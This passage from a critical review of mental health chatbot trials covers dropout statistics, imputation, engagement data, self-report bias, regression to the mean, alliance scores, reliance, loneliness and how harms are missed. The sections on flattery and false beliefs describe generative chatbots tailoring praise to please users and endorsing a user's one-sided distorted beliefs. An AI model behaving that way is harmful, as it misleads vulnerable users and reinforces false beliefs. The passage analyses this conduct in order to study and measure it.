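The mindfulness row shows that a single significant subgroup result can mean little. In short trials, programs with mindfulness content lost over three times as many people as programs without it (P = .02), while in longer trials they lost fewer. The reviewers made 36 comparisons (18 features at two trial lengths), and about two would come out significant by chance even if no feature mattered. The features also weren't assigned at random. A trial with human support, for example, may also have had more money, or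 sicker patients already in contact with a clinic.

Many of the programs were not really chatbots. Deprexis is an online course for depression written as a simulated dialogue, and Jabir and colleagues note that it is not explicitly presented as a conversational agent. Their main search missed 17 of the 41 trials, all of them tests of Deprexis or a similar program, ePST. They took 14 of these from two earlier reviews of conversational agents and found the other 3 by searching for the two programs by name. Fifteen trials tested a program with no visual character. Fourteen of them tested Deprexis or something based on it, and 12 of the 15 were long trials. So at least 11 of the 15 long trials tested Deprexis-type courses, and the 26.6% mostly measures dropout from online courses. The review also found that programs without a visual character lose more people, but this is essentially a comparison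 of Deprexis with everything else.

We don't yet have good evidence on whether generative chatbots keep more people in a trial. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions*, pooled 11 trials and found no significant difference in completion between chatbot and control groups (odds ratio 1.22 in the chatbots' favour, confidence interval 0.57 to 2.62). Completion also did not differ significantly between rule-based chatbots and those using older language-processing methods. The reviewers left chatbots based on large language models out of that comparison because everyone in one chatbot group had finished, which made the pooled odds ratio meaninglessly large.

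### What the missing people might have scored

Researchers can simply leave dropouts out of the analysis, but then they may be comparing people who liked the chatbot enough to stay with people who were patient enough to finish an ebook. Most try to fill the gaps instead, usually on the assumption that the scores are "missing at random". The name is misleading, because the assumption allows dropout to depend on anything the researchers recorded, such as the group or the starting score. It only rules out a further link with the unseen final score:

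$$P(\text{missing} \mid \text{recorded data, final score}) = P(\text{missing} \mid \text{recorded data})$$

Suppose two students in the ebook group are the same age and have the same starting score of 15, but only one gives a final score. If scores are missing at random, the absent student's final score is no more likely to be high or low than the other's. The assumption fails if students tend to leave because they feel better and lose interest, or because they feel too low to open the email. The trial's data can't test the assumption, because that would require the missing scores.

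Multiple imputation uses the assumption to fill the gaps. A statistical model estimates from the people who stayed how the final score depends on the recorded data. The software then predicts a score for each missing person and adds a random error, because real scores scatter around any prediction. It does this several times, producing *m* complete datasets with different guesses. The researchers analyse each dataset, average the *m* results and calculate the variance of that average as

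$$T = W + \left(1 + \frac{1}{m}\right)B$$

*W* is the average variance within the datasets, which reflects the usual uncertainty from a limited sample. *B* is the variance of the result between the datasets, which reflects the uncertainty about the missing scores. If different guesses give very different results, *B* is large and the confidence interval widens. But the interval doesn't account for the chance that the assumption is wrong.

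Fitzpatrick and colleagues used this method in the Woebot trial. The dropout rates correspond to about 3 of 34 students in the Woebot group and 11 of 36 in the ebook group, which matches Huang and colleagues' count of 31 and 25 who stayed. The trial paper gives a total of 12 dropouts rather than 14, perhaps because the researchers counted partial answers as data. Fitzpatrick and colleagues found no significant differences at the start between students who left and those who stayed. That is mildly reassuring, but with so few dropouts the check could easily miss a difference, and the method's assumption is about how students were doing at the end of the trial.

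A reader can test how much depends on it. Suppose the missing Woebot users really ended δ points worse on the PHQ-9 than the imputation assumed, and the missing ebook readers ended δ points better. The Woebot group's mean then rises by 3/34 of δ and the ebook group's falls by 11/36 of δ, so the published gap of 2.53 points becomes

$$\text{gap} = 2.53 - \left(\frac{3}{34} + \frac{11}{36}\right)\delta \approx 2.53 - 0.39\,\delta$$

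The published standard errors of the two means are 0.71 and 0.81, so the standard error of the gap is about 1.08. If that standard error is held fixed, the result changes as follows.

| δ | Gap in points | Approximate P |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.53 | .02 |
| 1 | 2.14 | .05 |
| 2 | 1.74 | .11 |
| 4 | 0.95 | .38 |
| 6.4 | 0 | 1 |

The gap disappears only if the imputation was wrong by about 6.4 points per person, which is more than a standard deviation and hard to believe. But an error of about one point, the difference between having one symptom on "several days" and not having it at all, is enough to remove statistical significance. So the trial gives reasonable grounds to think the Woebot group did better, but its P value depends on an assumption that could easily be off by a point.

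The estimated gap could also be too small. If the dropouts in both groups ended δ points worse than assumed, the gap would grow by 0.22δ, because the ebook group lost more people. Researchers rarely need to guess which assumption about dropouts is right. They can report the δ at which their conclusion changes and let readers judge whether it is plausible. This works just as well for a generative chatbot as for a scripted one.

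The Woebot paper's P value for depression may come only from the students with complete data, although the paper describes it as an intention-to-treat result. The test has 48 degrees of freedom, which fits an analysis of about 51 people. An analysis of all 70 students would have about 67 degrees of freedom.

### Four times the use and the same relief

The best evidence on disengagement from a generative product comes from a trial of Limbic Care, an app from the London company Limbic. In *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*, McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues (2026) recruited 540 American adults who had raised anxiety or depression scores and were not in therapy. They randomly assigned 322 to six weeks of the app and 218 to six weeks of a digital workbook, then excluded nine people from the workbook group who had been exposed to both.

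Both groups got the same CBT curriculum and chose a course on low mood, worry or sleep. The workbook presented the material as text, pictures and blank boxes. The app is a hybrid in which classifiers check users' messages and the language model's replies. It turned the exercises into conversations and also offered open-ended chat and "guided sessions", in which the chatbot explored a problem with the user and then suggested a suitable exercise.

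The researchers paid participants for completing surveys but not for using the app or workbook, and told them so. This clearly separates people who dropped out of the study from people who only stopped using the app or workbook. In the sixth week, 83% of each group still filled in the survey, although use had fallen steeply.

| Use per person | App | Workbook |
|---|---|---|
| Times opened, week 1 | 2.9 | 1.8 |
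| Times opened, week 6 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Minutes, week 1 | 20.6 | 6.8 |
| Minutes, week 6 | 5.2 | 0.5 |
| Times opened, whole trial | 9.6 | 3.9 |
| Minutes, whole trial | 60.7 | 15.9 |

Over the whole trial, people opened the app 2.4 times as often as the workbook and used it for 3.8 times as long. These ratios are probably a little too high, because 10% of the workbook group printed their copy and the researchers couldn't track how much they used it. The difference in time spent shrank from about 14 minutes a week to about 5. McFadyen and colleagues write that the app's advantage grew over time, which is true of the ratio, because workbook use fell almost to nothing.

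The extra use did not lead to a larger drop in symptoms. Anxiety on the GAD-7 fell by 2.46 points in the app group and 3.13 in the workbook group, and depression on the PHQ-9 fell by 2.67 and 2.68 points, respectively. The workbook group started with slightly higher scores, which left more room to fall, and in the statistical model the rate of change did not differ significantly between the groups on either questionnaire.

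This null result is more informative than the near-tie between ChatMind and ChatGPT. Multiplied by six, the model's weekly confidence intervals for the difference run from 0.4 points in the app's favour to 0.8 in the workbook's on the GAD-7, and from 0.9 in the app's favour to 0.3 in the workbook's on the PHQ-9. A two-point difference over six weeks is therefore very unlikely if scores are missing at random, as the model assumes. Because the two groups lost people at the same rate, the same error about the missing scores in both groups would cancel out. Errors in opposite directions would shift the result by only 0.34 points for each point of δ.

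McFadyen and colleagues planned to check for bias from dropout by comparing the people who completed the study in each group, but abandoned the comparison because the treatments themselves might affect who leaves. That possibility is a reason to interpret the comparison carefully, but it is also the reason to make it. They also registered the trial as a test of whether the app was at most a set margin worse than the workbook, then analysed it as a test of whether one was better than the other.

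The trial found no difference in adverse events. Each weekly survey asked about new physical or mental health problems, and 37.0% of the app group and 38.3% of the workbook group reported at least one. None of these problems met the trial's definition of a serious event, and only one of the 190 reports from the app group mentioned the app negatively. For the comparison, the researchers imputed answers missing from skipped surveys. Imputation is riskier for harms than for symptoms, because someone upset by a chatbot may stop answering surveys for that reason.

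### Why more use need not mean more benefit

One explanation for the Limbic result is that the app group used its materials very little, even though it used them four times as much as the other group. Its use totaled about an hour over six weeks, roughly the length of a single session with a therapist. The researchers had encouraged people to use the materials four times a week, or 24 times in all, but the app group used them fewer than ten times.

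Minutes also measure different things in the two groups, because a conversation takes longer than a page of text with the same content. Some of the extra time may have gone into typing and waiting for replies. *Digital Mental Health Research Priorities, Revisited*, a journal editorial, lists minutes, sessions, completed modules and conversational turns as possible measures of dose, and treats the choice as unsettled. None of these measures includes the times when people notice and question a distorted thought without the app, which is the skill CBT is supposed to teach.

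Within the trial, people who used their materials more improved faster. McFadyen and colleagues split each group at its median time of use and found that the heavier users' scores fell about 0.9 points more over six weeks on both questionnaires. They take this as a sign that the materials helped and that the improvement was not just regression to the mean, the tendency of people selected for high scores to score lower the next time.

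That inference is weak. Heavier users may be more motivated, have more free time or have more faith in self-help, any of which could accompany faster recovery. The split between heavy and light users also used a separate median for each group. Average use was much lower in the workbook group, so many of its "heavy" users probably spent less time than the app's "light" users. Yet the link between use and improvement did not differ significantly between the groups. If more time led to more improvement, the app group should have improved more than the workbook group.

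People may also use a chatbot more because they feel worse. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* describes a four-week experiment by researchers at MIT and OpenAI with 981 people. Those who chose to spend more time with the chatbot were lonelier, socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on it. The experiment didn't assign the amount of time, so loneliness may have caused the heavier use, resulted from it, or both. Either way, when a company reports long sessions as a sign of success, those sessions may come from its unhappiest users. *Patterns of Engagement With an AI Conversational Agent for Mental Health* notes that higher engagement with digital mental health programs does not consistently predict better outcomes, and that counting sessions treats them all as equivalent.

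### The people who chose guided sessions

McFadyen and colleagues then found that app users who did more guided sessions improved faster on anxiety and on the Work and Social Adjustment Scale, a 0-to-40 measure of how much mental health problems interfere with daily life. No other feature was significantly linked to improvement.

They also compared three groups: 94 app users who had done guided sessions, 94 who had used only the exercises or lessons, and 90 people who had used the workbook for at least five minutes and six pages. Anxiety, depression and sleep problems fell at similar rates in all three. On the adjustment scale, guided-session users improved by 0.37 points a week more than workbook users, a difference of about 2.2 points over six weeks.

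Participants chose for themselves whether to do a guided session. Someone who works through a problem with a chatbot may be more ready to change than someone who skims a lesson, and would perhaps have improved faster with the workbook too. The researchers adjusted for total time of use and for differences at the start, but they did not measure readiness to change. They also tested four features against four outcomes without correcting for the number of tests. The advantage on anxiety found among app users did not reappear in the comparison with workbook users.

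Limbic's own data show how misleading self-selection can be. The researchers calculated how many people the trial needed using records of 240 patients in therapy with England's National Health Service. Anxiety improvement differed by 0.8 points between patients who had chosen to install and log in to the app and those who never had. The trial was large enough to detect an effect of about that size, but found none. The app may help patients who also have human therapists, as these patients did, but it is equally possible that those who install an app would have done well anyway.

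McFadyen and colleagues acknowledge the problem and call the finding a hypothesis. They propose the right test, which is to randomize access to guided sessions. This is easier with software than with most treatments, since a developer can switch a feature off for half the users.

### How long people keep using generative chatbots

*Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, a scoping review of 21 studies from 11 countries, reports that engagement commonly fell over time. Better conversation was supposed to relieve the boredom that made people abandon scripted chatbots, but so far it has not stopped the decline. The reviewers attribute the decline to limited interactivity and to a loss of trust after the chatbot gave inaccurate or unsuitable replies. Users of scripted chatbots also complained of replies that missed the point, but a generative chatbot can lose their trust in a new way, by inventing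 something false.

Clare, a chatbot that people can text or phone, is built on a version of Meta's Llama model. Schäfer, Krause and Köhler (2026), in *Engagement, Feasibility, and Perceived Alliance*, followed 348 people who had signed up through online adverts and started using it. Calls and messages peaked in the first week. Only 53 people met the criteria for the four-week analysis and 21 for the eight-week one. The criteria required both continued use and a completed questionnaire, so these counts can't show how many people stopped using Clare and how many dropped out of the study.

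At four weeks, life satisfaction among those who remained had risen by 6.2 points on a scale from 5 to 35. We can learn very little about Clare from that figure, because 85% of users were missing from the analysis. The analysis also left out anyone who reported suicidal thoughts during the follow-up, which probably removed some of the people who were doing worst. Schäfer and colleagues write that the changes cannot be attributed to the chatbot.

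Retention appears much better in a study of Mental, an app its makers market mainly to men. *Real-World Engagement With a Generative AI Conversational Agent for Mental Health Support* (McAlister, Jewell and Huberty, 2026) analysed 5,082 users, 69.4% of whom came back after their first session. But all of them were paying subscribers, and the researchers had excluded the 10,224 American users who didn't pay, about two thirds of the total. The users analysed averaged 11.8 sessions each, with a standard deviation of 42.5, which means that a small number of very heavy users pulled the average up.

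The study's finding that users followed 92.6% of sessions with another one adds almost nothing to the average of 11.8 sessions per user. Each user has exactly one last session, so about 1 − 1/11.8, or 92%, of sessions must be followed by another. A few heavy users can produce that figure even if most people leave early.

These numbers also cannot be compared with those from scripted chatbots. Students in the Woebot trial checked in about 12 times in two weeks, more than Limbic's users did in six, but Woebot messaged them every day or two, while the Limbic trial deliberately sent no reminders to use the app. To find out whether generated conversation holds people's interest longer, researchers would need to test both kinds of chatbot with the same reminders and similar participants.

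### Fake participants

Some apparent dropouts may be bots rather than people. Fitzpatrick and colleagues excluded 45 probable bots from the Woebot trial, 39% of all those who answered the email check. The researchers identified them by their unusual, almost identical addresses and identical replies. The bots may have been set up to collect the payment for each assessment.

If the researchers had missed the fake participants, random assignment would have spread them across both groups. A fake participant gains nothing from a chatbot, so if a share *f* of each group is fake, the measured effect shrinks to (1 − *f*) times the real one. With 39% fakes, the Woebot trial's gap of 2.53 points would have shrunk to about 1.5, and the extra noise could have hidden it.

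Fake participants do more damage when researchers remove them from only one group. A bot used to collect study payments may answer every survey without opening the chatbot. If the analysis then excludes people who never used the chatbot, it removes the fakes from the chatbot group but leaves those in the waitlist group, who had no chatbot to open. Researchers therefore need to screen for fakes before assigning anyone to a group, as Fitzpatrick and colleagues did.

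Their method would catch far fewer fake participants today, because a language model can write 45 different replies in seconds. Enrolling people in person or by video is safer but costs more. Fake participants might also explain part of the difference in dropout that Jabir and colleagues found between remote and in-person enrolment, since a bot that registers remotely and never returns looks like a dropout.

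Real people can also give false answers. The Limbic trial recruited through Prolific, a company whose panel members take part in studies for pay, and admitted only those above a threshold for anxiety or depression, so some applicants had a reason to exaggerate their symptoms at the start. If they answered honestly later, their scores would fall and they would appear to have recovered. This would affect both groups about equally, so it can't explain a difference between them, but it could account for part of the two to three points by which both groups improved.

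## What counts as improvement

Exaggerated answers matter because chatbot trials measure improvement almost entirely by asking participants how they feel. In *Evaluating Conversational Agents for Mental Health*, Jabir, Martinengo and colleagues (2023) listed what 32 studies of mental health chatbots had measured. They searched for studies in April 2021, before ChatGPT was released, and included some without a control group. The 32 studies used 203 instruments, 150 of which appeared in only one study. Of the 123 instruments that measured health rather than users' opinions of the program, 120 were questionnaires that participants filled in about themselves. The other three used conversation logs or sensors for breathing and sweating.

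For more than half of the instruments, the studies cited no evidence of validity, usually because the researchers had written or adapted the questions themselves. The studies cited such evidence more often for health questionnaires than for other instruments, though an instrument without a citation may still be valid. Only eight instruments came with evidence that they detect change over time, which is what a trial most needs them to do.

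The studies used five self-report questionnaires on average, and one used 16. If a chatbot has no effect and researchers run five independent tests at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. With 16 tests it is 56%. The true risk is lower because real questionnaires overlap, but scales that are supposed to measure the same thing can still give different results, as the two depression questionnaires in the ChatMind trial did. Naming one main outcome before the trial starts solves most of this problem.

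Follow-up was short. Researchers took 70 of the 123 health measures only twice, before the treatment and right after it. They took another 20 a third time, typically 2 to 12 weeks later.

### Participants as judges of their own improvement

The PHQ-9 is a sound questionnaire, but the people filling it in usually know whether they got the chatbot. Suppose people who got it mark their symptoms half a point too low, out of hope or gratitude, and people on the waitlist mark theirs half a point too high, out of disappointment. The trial would then show a one-point benefit even if the program did nothing. That is about 40% of the gap in the first Woebot trial, and recruiting more people would not reduce this bias.

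Participants' answers to a questionnaire can change even when their symptoms don't. Expectation can have a different effect, since people who expect to feel better may really feel better. A questionnaire can't separate the two. Sohn and colleagues assessed the risk of bias in 39 randomised trials and flagged outcome measurement more often than any other problem. They recommend that future trials use standardised ratings by clinicians.

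In a clinician-rated assessment, a trained interviewer asks about symptoms such as sleep, appetite and mood, and scores everyone's answers by the same rules. The interviewer should be blinded, which means not knowing which group the participant is in. A participant can easily break the blinding by mentioning "the app", so researchers ask participants not to talk about their treatment. They can also ask the interviewer to guess each person's group at the end. If the guesses are right much more often than chance would predict, the blinding has failed. Even a blinded interviewer relies on what participants choose to say, so some of the bias remains. Interviews also cost far more than an online form, but a trial with 500 participants could interview a random 100 of them and check whether the interviewers' ratings agree with the participants' own.

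Longer follow-up also helps distinguish real recovery from gratitude and novelty, which probably wear off sooner. It fixes a timing problem too. The PHQ-9 covers the past two weeks, so the final answers in the two-week Woebot trial covered the whole trial, including the first day. Sohn and colleagues list a trial that tested a generative chatbot called Philobot for four days, also with the PHQ-9. Unless the researchers changed the questionnaire's wording, ten of the fourteen days it covered came before participants had the chatbot.

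Waitlist trials are poorly suited to long follow-up, because the comparison ends as soon as the people on the waitlist get the treatment. Researchers who want to know whether a benefit lasts six months need an active control, or a waitlist group that goes untreated for that long.

### Scores that fall without treatment

A depression score reflects a person's usual state, but also temporary things such as a bad fortnight or a poor night's sleep before the survey. A trial that admits only people with high scores will catch many of them at a temporary peak, which is what causes regression to the mean. Its size is easy to estimate. Let *x* be the starting score, *m* the mean of the population the participants come from, and *r* the correlation between scores on the two occasions. If the population's mean and spread stay the same, the expected second score is *m* + *r*(*x* − *m*), so the expected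 fall is

$$x - [m + r(x - m)] = (1 - r)(x - m)$$

If first and second scores correlate at 0.8 and the population mean is 5, a group that starts with an average score of 14 would be expected to fall by 0.2 × 9, or 1.8 points, through regression to the mean, without any treatment.

Without a control group, a study can't separate a chatbot's effect from regression to the mean, the tendency of people selected for high scores to score closer to average when retested. In *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, Graupensperger, Ward and colleagues (2026) tested an early generative chatbot on 125 adults selected for symptoms of depression or anxiety. They measured depression with the PHQ-8, which is the PHQ-9 without the question on suicidal thoughts. After two weeks, the average score had fallen by 1.30 points from 10.14. If the population average is 5 and the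 correlation between the two scores is 0.8, regression to the mean would account for about 1.03 of those points. If the correlation is 0.75, it would account for nearly all of them.

Graupensperger and colleagues, who worked for the company developing the chatbot, also found that people with worse symptoms improved more, and suggested that the chatbot may help them more. But the formula predicts the same pattern without any treatment, because each extra point at the start adds 1 − *r* points to the expected fall. On the GAD-7, each extra starting point went with 0.27 points of extra improvement, which is what a correlation of 0.73 would produce. The slope for depression was steeper and harder to interpret, because the paper's regression table gives 0.64 while its effect sizes imply about 0.45. The researchers concede that regression to the mean is possible, but argue that the improvements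 look larger than those usually seen on waitlists. That comparison relies on participants from other studies, so it can't rule out regression to the mean.

In a randomised trial, regression to the mean affects both groups alike. Suppose everyone starts at 14 and the chatbot lowers scores by 2 points. If the waitlist group falls to 12.2, the chatbot group falls to 10.2. The chatbot group's fall of 3.8 points is nearly twice the real effect, but the difference between the groups is still 2 points.

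Sohn and colleagues suggest that regression to the mean may partly explain why chatbots had larger effects in trials of people with more severe symptoms. This is probably a mistake, because the effects they pooled are differences between randomised groups, in which regression to the mean cancels out. A simpler explanation is that someone who starts with a symptom score of 3 has little room to improve.

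### How large a change a patient would notice

A real difference in scores can be too small for patients to notice. To find the smallest change that they do notice, researchers give them the questionnaire twice and also ask whether they feel better, worse or the same. The average change among those who feel slightly better is one estimate of the threshold. For the PHQ-9, a common rule of thumb is 5 points, the width of one severity band. Some estimates are lower, around 2 points for people with milder symptoms, so 5 points is not a firm threshold.

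Typical chatbot effects fall between these figures. Woebot finished 2.53 points ahead of the ebook, ChatMind 2.67 points ahead of no treatment and Nancy 2.95 points ahead of a waitlist. The pooled effect of *g* = 0.31 equals about 1.8 points at the Woebot trial's standard deviation of 5.9.

Some people in these trials may have noticed a benefit even though the average benefit was below the threshold. The threshold applies to one person's change, while the trial result is a difference between averages. An average benefit of 2.5 points could mean that everyone gained 2.5, or that half gained 5 and half gained nothing. Suppose scores fall by an average of 2 points in the control group and 4.5 in the chatbot group, and individual changes in both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5. Then 27% of the control group and 46% of the chatbot group improve by at least 5 points. About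 one person in five gets a noticeable improvement they would not have had otherwise, which is worth having from a cheap program.

Trials should therefore report the share of each group that passes the threshold as well as the averages. The chatbot group's share means little without the untreated group's, since more than a quarter of the untreated people in this example also pass.

### The bond with a chatbot

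Many trials also measure working alliance, the bond between a client and a therapist and their agreement on goals and tasks. In human therapy, clients with a strong alliance tend to have better results, so developers have been keen to show that chatbots can form one. The usual questionnaire is the Working Alliance Inventory-Short Revised. It has four statements each about bond, goals and tasks, which people rate from 1 to 5.

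Two large studies of scripted chatbots used the Working Alliance Inventory, replacing the word "therapist" with the chatbot's name. Darcy, Daniels and colleagues (2021), in *Evidence of Human-Level Bonds Established With a Digital Conversational Agent*, analysed answers that 36,070 Woebot users gave within five days of first using it. Beatty, Malik and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Therapeutic Alliance With a Free-Text CBT Conversational Agent (Wysa)*, did the same with 1,205 Wysa users who had symptoms of depression or anxiety. Wysa could interpret free text at the time, but its replies were still prewritten.

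| Average rating | Woebot | Wysa |
|---|---|---|
| Bond (four statements) | 3.84 | 3.98 |
| Goals (four statements) | 3.25 | 3.62 |
| Tasks (four statements) | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| The chatbot and I respect each other | 4.20 | 4.40 |
| I believe the chatbot likes me | 3.89 | 3.72 |
| I am clearer about how I might change | 2.53 | 2.92 |

Both papers compare their bond scores with about 4.0 in individual outpatient therapy and 3.8 in group CBT. The comparison is weak. The group CBT figure comes from 26 people in a trial for chronic tinnitus, and both papers also take from that trial their cut-off of 3.45 for a high bond. The clients in human therapy had been in treatment for weeks when they gave their scores, while the chatbot users had used the program for a few days. Neither paper tested the differences statistically, and the chatbots' makers employed all of the Woebot researchers and some of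 the Wysa ones.

The people who answered are also unlikely to be typical. Darcy and colleagues had 177,212 eligible users, but about 80% are missing from the results, and users who disliked Woebot were probably less likely to rate it. Wysa invited 67,215 people, although only those with symptoms could be included. When Beatty and colleagues repeated the questionnaire three days later, 226 people answered and the average bond score was 4.05. The change from the first questionnaire was not significant, but Beatty and colleagues conclude in their abstract that alliance improved over time.

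A deeper objection is that the words change their meaning when the therapist is software. Woebot does not like anyone, so a user who agrees that it likes them is either mistaken or means something looser, perhaps that its messages are friendly. *Does the Digital Therapeutic Alliance Exist?*, a review, mentions a trial in which a chatbot got higher alliance scores than a self-help book (*d* = 0.83), but it is hard to see how a book could have done well on statements about mutual respect. Users do describe something real to them. In *The Digital Therapeutic Alliance With Mental Health Chatbots*, a diary study, 18 of 26 participants reported a strong or light bond with at least one chatbot. But people can also be fond of objects, and a high alliance score can't show whether fondness for a chatbot helps users improve the way a bond with a therapist does.

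In the table, users rated the statements about respect and liking much higher than the one about change. A few days is early for anyone to see how they might change, so the gap doesn't count heavily against either program, but it does show that users can warm to a chatbot before it has helped them.

### When the model can flatter

Woebot's writers could make it friendly, but only with the same lines for everyone. A language model can tailor its praise to each user, and developers usually train it on human ratings, which favor replies people like to hear. A generative chatbot's high bond score may therefore reflect how well it pleases users rather than how effective its therapy is.

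Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They made five versions of one language model, ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking, by adding or subtracting a pattern in the model's internal calculations. They randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one version, which they talked to briefly every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation.

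On scales from 0 to 100, the relationship-seeking versions raised users' sense of connection and of being understood by 10.3 points compared with the relationship-avoiding ones. They raised ratings of helpfulness by only 0.2 points, with a confidence interval from −1.9 to 2.3. Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to psychosocial health. So a developer can produce much of what the bond statements measure by changing the model's manner, without making the conversations more helpful. The participants were ordinary adults, not patients, and half of them discussed politics, so a warm manner might do more for someone in distress.

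Graupensperger and colleagues' pilot fits this result, although it had no control group. People who felt heard and validated after a week also reported a stronger alliance, and this experience had the largest coefficient of the six the researchers examined. But later improvement was significantly related to feeling in the first conversation that the replies were personalised (*r* = −0.29, where a negative value means fewer symptoms), not to feeling validated. A therapist who only validates people may be pleasant to talk to but isn't very effective, and the same is probably true of a chatbot.

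Alliance is still worth measuring as a description of users' experience, but it should not replace measures of symptoms. A better test of its value would be to randomise the warmth of a therapy chatbot, as Kirk and colleagues did with a general-purpose chatbot, and see whether the groups with a stronger bond also recover faster.

### Reliance

Trials of scripted chatbots rarely measured whether people came to depend on them. Only 4 of the 203 instruments in the 2023 review by Jabir and colleagues measured social functioning, and none of the review's categories covers emotional reliance. The omission was reasonable for programs like Woebot, whose conversations lasted 5 to 10 minutes. Some students in its first trial did call it "a friend", but its scripted material was limited, whereas a language model can continue a conversation for hours.

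In the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, people relied slightly more on the relationship-seeking versions than on the relationship-avoiding ones, scoring 2.7 points higher on a measure that covered wanting to discuss problems with the AI between sessions and acting on its advice. The study's main measure of attachment was separation distress, the sadness people felt when the week's conversations ended. It was 6.0 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions and rose over the month. But people came to enjoy these versions less. At first they found them 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, but by the twentieth session the difference was only 4 points. Neither a satisfaction survey nor a count of sessions would reveal that people were getting more attached to something they enjoyed less.

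*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week experiment by researchers at MIT and OpenAI in which heavier users were lonelier. The researchers asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice with personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics. They measured loneliness (scored 1 to 4), socialising with people (0 to 5), emotional dependence on the chatbot (1 to 5) and problematic use (1 to 5), which means compulsive use with bad consequences.

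The differences between the groups were small. People assigned personal topics ended slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics (a coefficient of 0.03), but less dependent on the chatbot (−0.06). Because loneliness and dependence can move in opposite directions, a trial that measures only one may miss a problem with the other. The engaging voice was associated with less dependence than text after adjusting for time spent (−0.11). But people talked to the voices for longer than they typed, and longer use was associated with more dependence, so the adjustment makes the voices look better than a plain comparison of the randomised groups would.

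Participants averaged only 5.3 minutes a day, so the study provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours. The researchers also took their baseline measure of dependence after a week of use, when some dependence may already have formed.

### Loneliness

In the same experiment, loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, but so did socialising. No group went without a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

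Other trials did have a comparison group. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 adults to spend ten minutes a day for 21 days either talking to Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games such as Wordle. Among the 155 who finished, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that, four weeks later, the word games were more habit-forming than the chatbot. Most people evidently do not get addicted to a chatbot by using it for ten minutes a day, though the study was too small to detect a problem that affects only a few.

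Guingrich and Graziano's results also illustrate why asking people whether a chatbot helped them is not the same as measuring whether their lives improved. The more humanlike people thought Replika was, the more they said it had improved their relationships with family and friends, with a correlation of 0.71 on the last day. Yet seeing it as humanlike had no significant link with their scores on a separate 18-item scale of social health.

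Li and colleagues' preregistered study, *Is a Random Human Peer Better than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, had 296 first-semester students spend two weeks either texting a random fellow student, chatting with a supportive chatbot or writing one sentence a day in a journal. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that only the students who texted a person became less lonely, and that the chatbot did no better than the journal. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* puts the reduction at about 9%.

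In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), loneliness averaged 36.6 just before a conversation and was about 7.6 points lower just after it. This seems to contradict the results above, but it is a change within a single session. Over the week, loneliness also gradually fell in the control group, perhaps because the daily check-ins felt caring. A chatbot may well relieve loneliness for an evening but leave it unchanged two weeks later. Trials need to measure both the immediate and the later effect, and the later one matters more for treatment.

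### Help-seeking and false beliefs

A chatbot might keep people from seeking other help, but a count of therapist visits can't show this, because visits may also fall when people recover. At each assessment, researchers can ask participants in every group whether they contacted a doctor, a therapist, a helpline or a friend, and whether they wanted to but decided against it. It is a warning sign if the chatbot group makes fewer contacts than the control group but its symptoms are no better.

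False beliefs are harder to measure. A user might worry that their coworkers don't like them. Woebot could agree that the coworkers were hostile only if a writer had scripted that line, but a language model can agree after hearing only the user's side. The user may then feel understood, rate their bond with the chatbot highly and even score lower on the PHQ-9 that week, while becoming more certain of the belief and starting to avoid the office.

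To detect this, a trial could have participants write down a few troubling beliefs at the start, rate from 0 to 100 how sure they are of each, and repeat the ratings at the end. Some of the beliefs will be true, but random assignment should spread those evenly, so a difference between the groups would show that the chatbot had made people more or less certain. A short quiz can cover matters with a known answer, such as whether it is safe to stop an antidepressant suddenly. Kirk and colleagues found that four weeks of conversations shifted a different kind of belief, people's views on whether AI is conscious.

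Averages can hide the cases that matter most. If one person in a hundred becomes 50 points more certain that their neighbours are spying on them and no one else changes, the group's mean rises by half a point, which an ordinary trial would not detect. Researchers should also count the people whose certainty rises sharply and read their conversations.

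## How harms are counted and missed

Someone who becomes certain during a trial that their neighbours are spying on them has had an adverse event, whether or not the chatbot encouraged the belief. The definition deliberately ignores cause, because researchers who recorded only the harms they blamed on the treatment would miss any they hadn't expected. Sohn and colleagues found that 23 of their 39 chatbot trials reported neither systematic safety monitoring nor data on adverse events. The participants in those 23 trials may all have been fine, but a reader can't tell whether there was no harm or nobody asked about it.

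### From the event to the published paper

A chatbot in a remote trial might encourage a user who worries that their coworkers don't like them to confront the whole office. If the confrontation goes badly, the user could stop sleeping, start thinking about suicide and spend a night in hospital. These events will appear in a journal only if the researchers notice them, record them, grade their severity, judge their cause and report them.

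If a user's depression worsens and they go to hospital, a therapist in a clinic would probably hear about it at the next appointment. A remote trial without clinicians has no appointments, and the next questionnaire may be weeks away. The user's PHQ-9 score will rise, but the PHQ-9 has no question about hospital visits. Some researchers use the PHQ-8 instead, which also leaves out the question about suicidal thoughts, often because nobody on the team could respond in time to a worrying answer. The user may have told the chatbot everything, but if the program only replies with a helpline number, no human learns of it.

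If a user mentions a hospital visit in a comment box, someone on the team has to recognise it as an adverse event, which is hard without a written definition. In a trial of a depression treatment, worsening depression is both an outcome and an adverse event, and a team can easily count it only as an outcome. In *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues (2026) reviewed 21 studies of generative chatbots and found that none defined an adverse event and only two had a formal process for monitoring adverse events.

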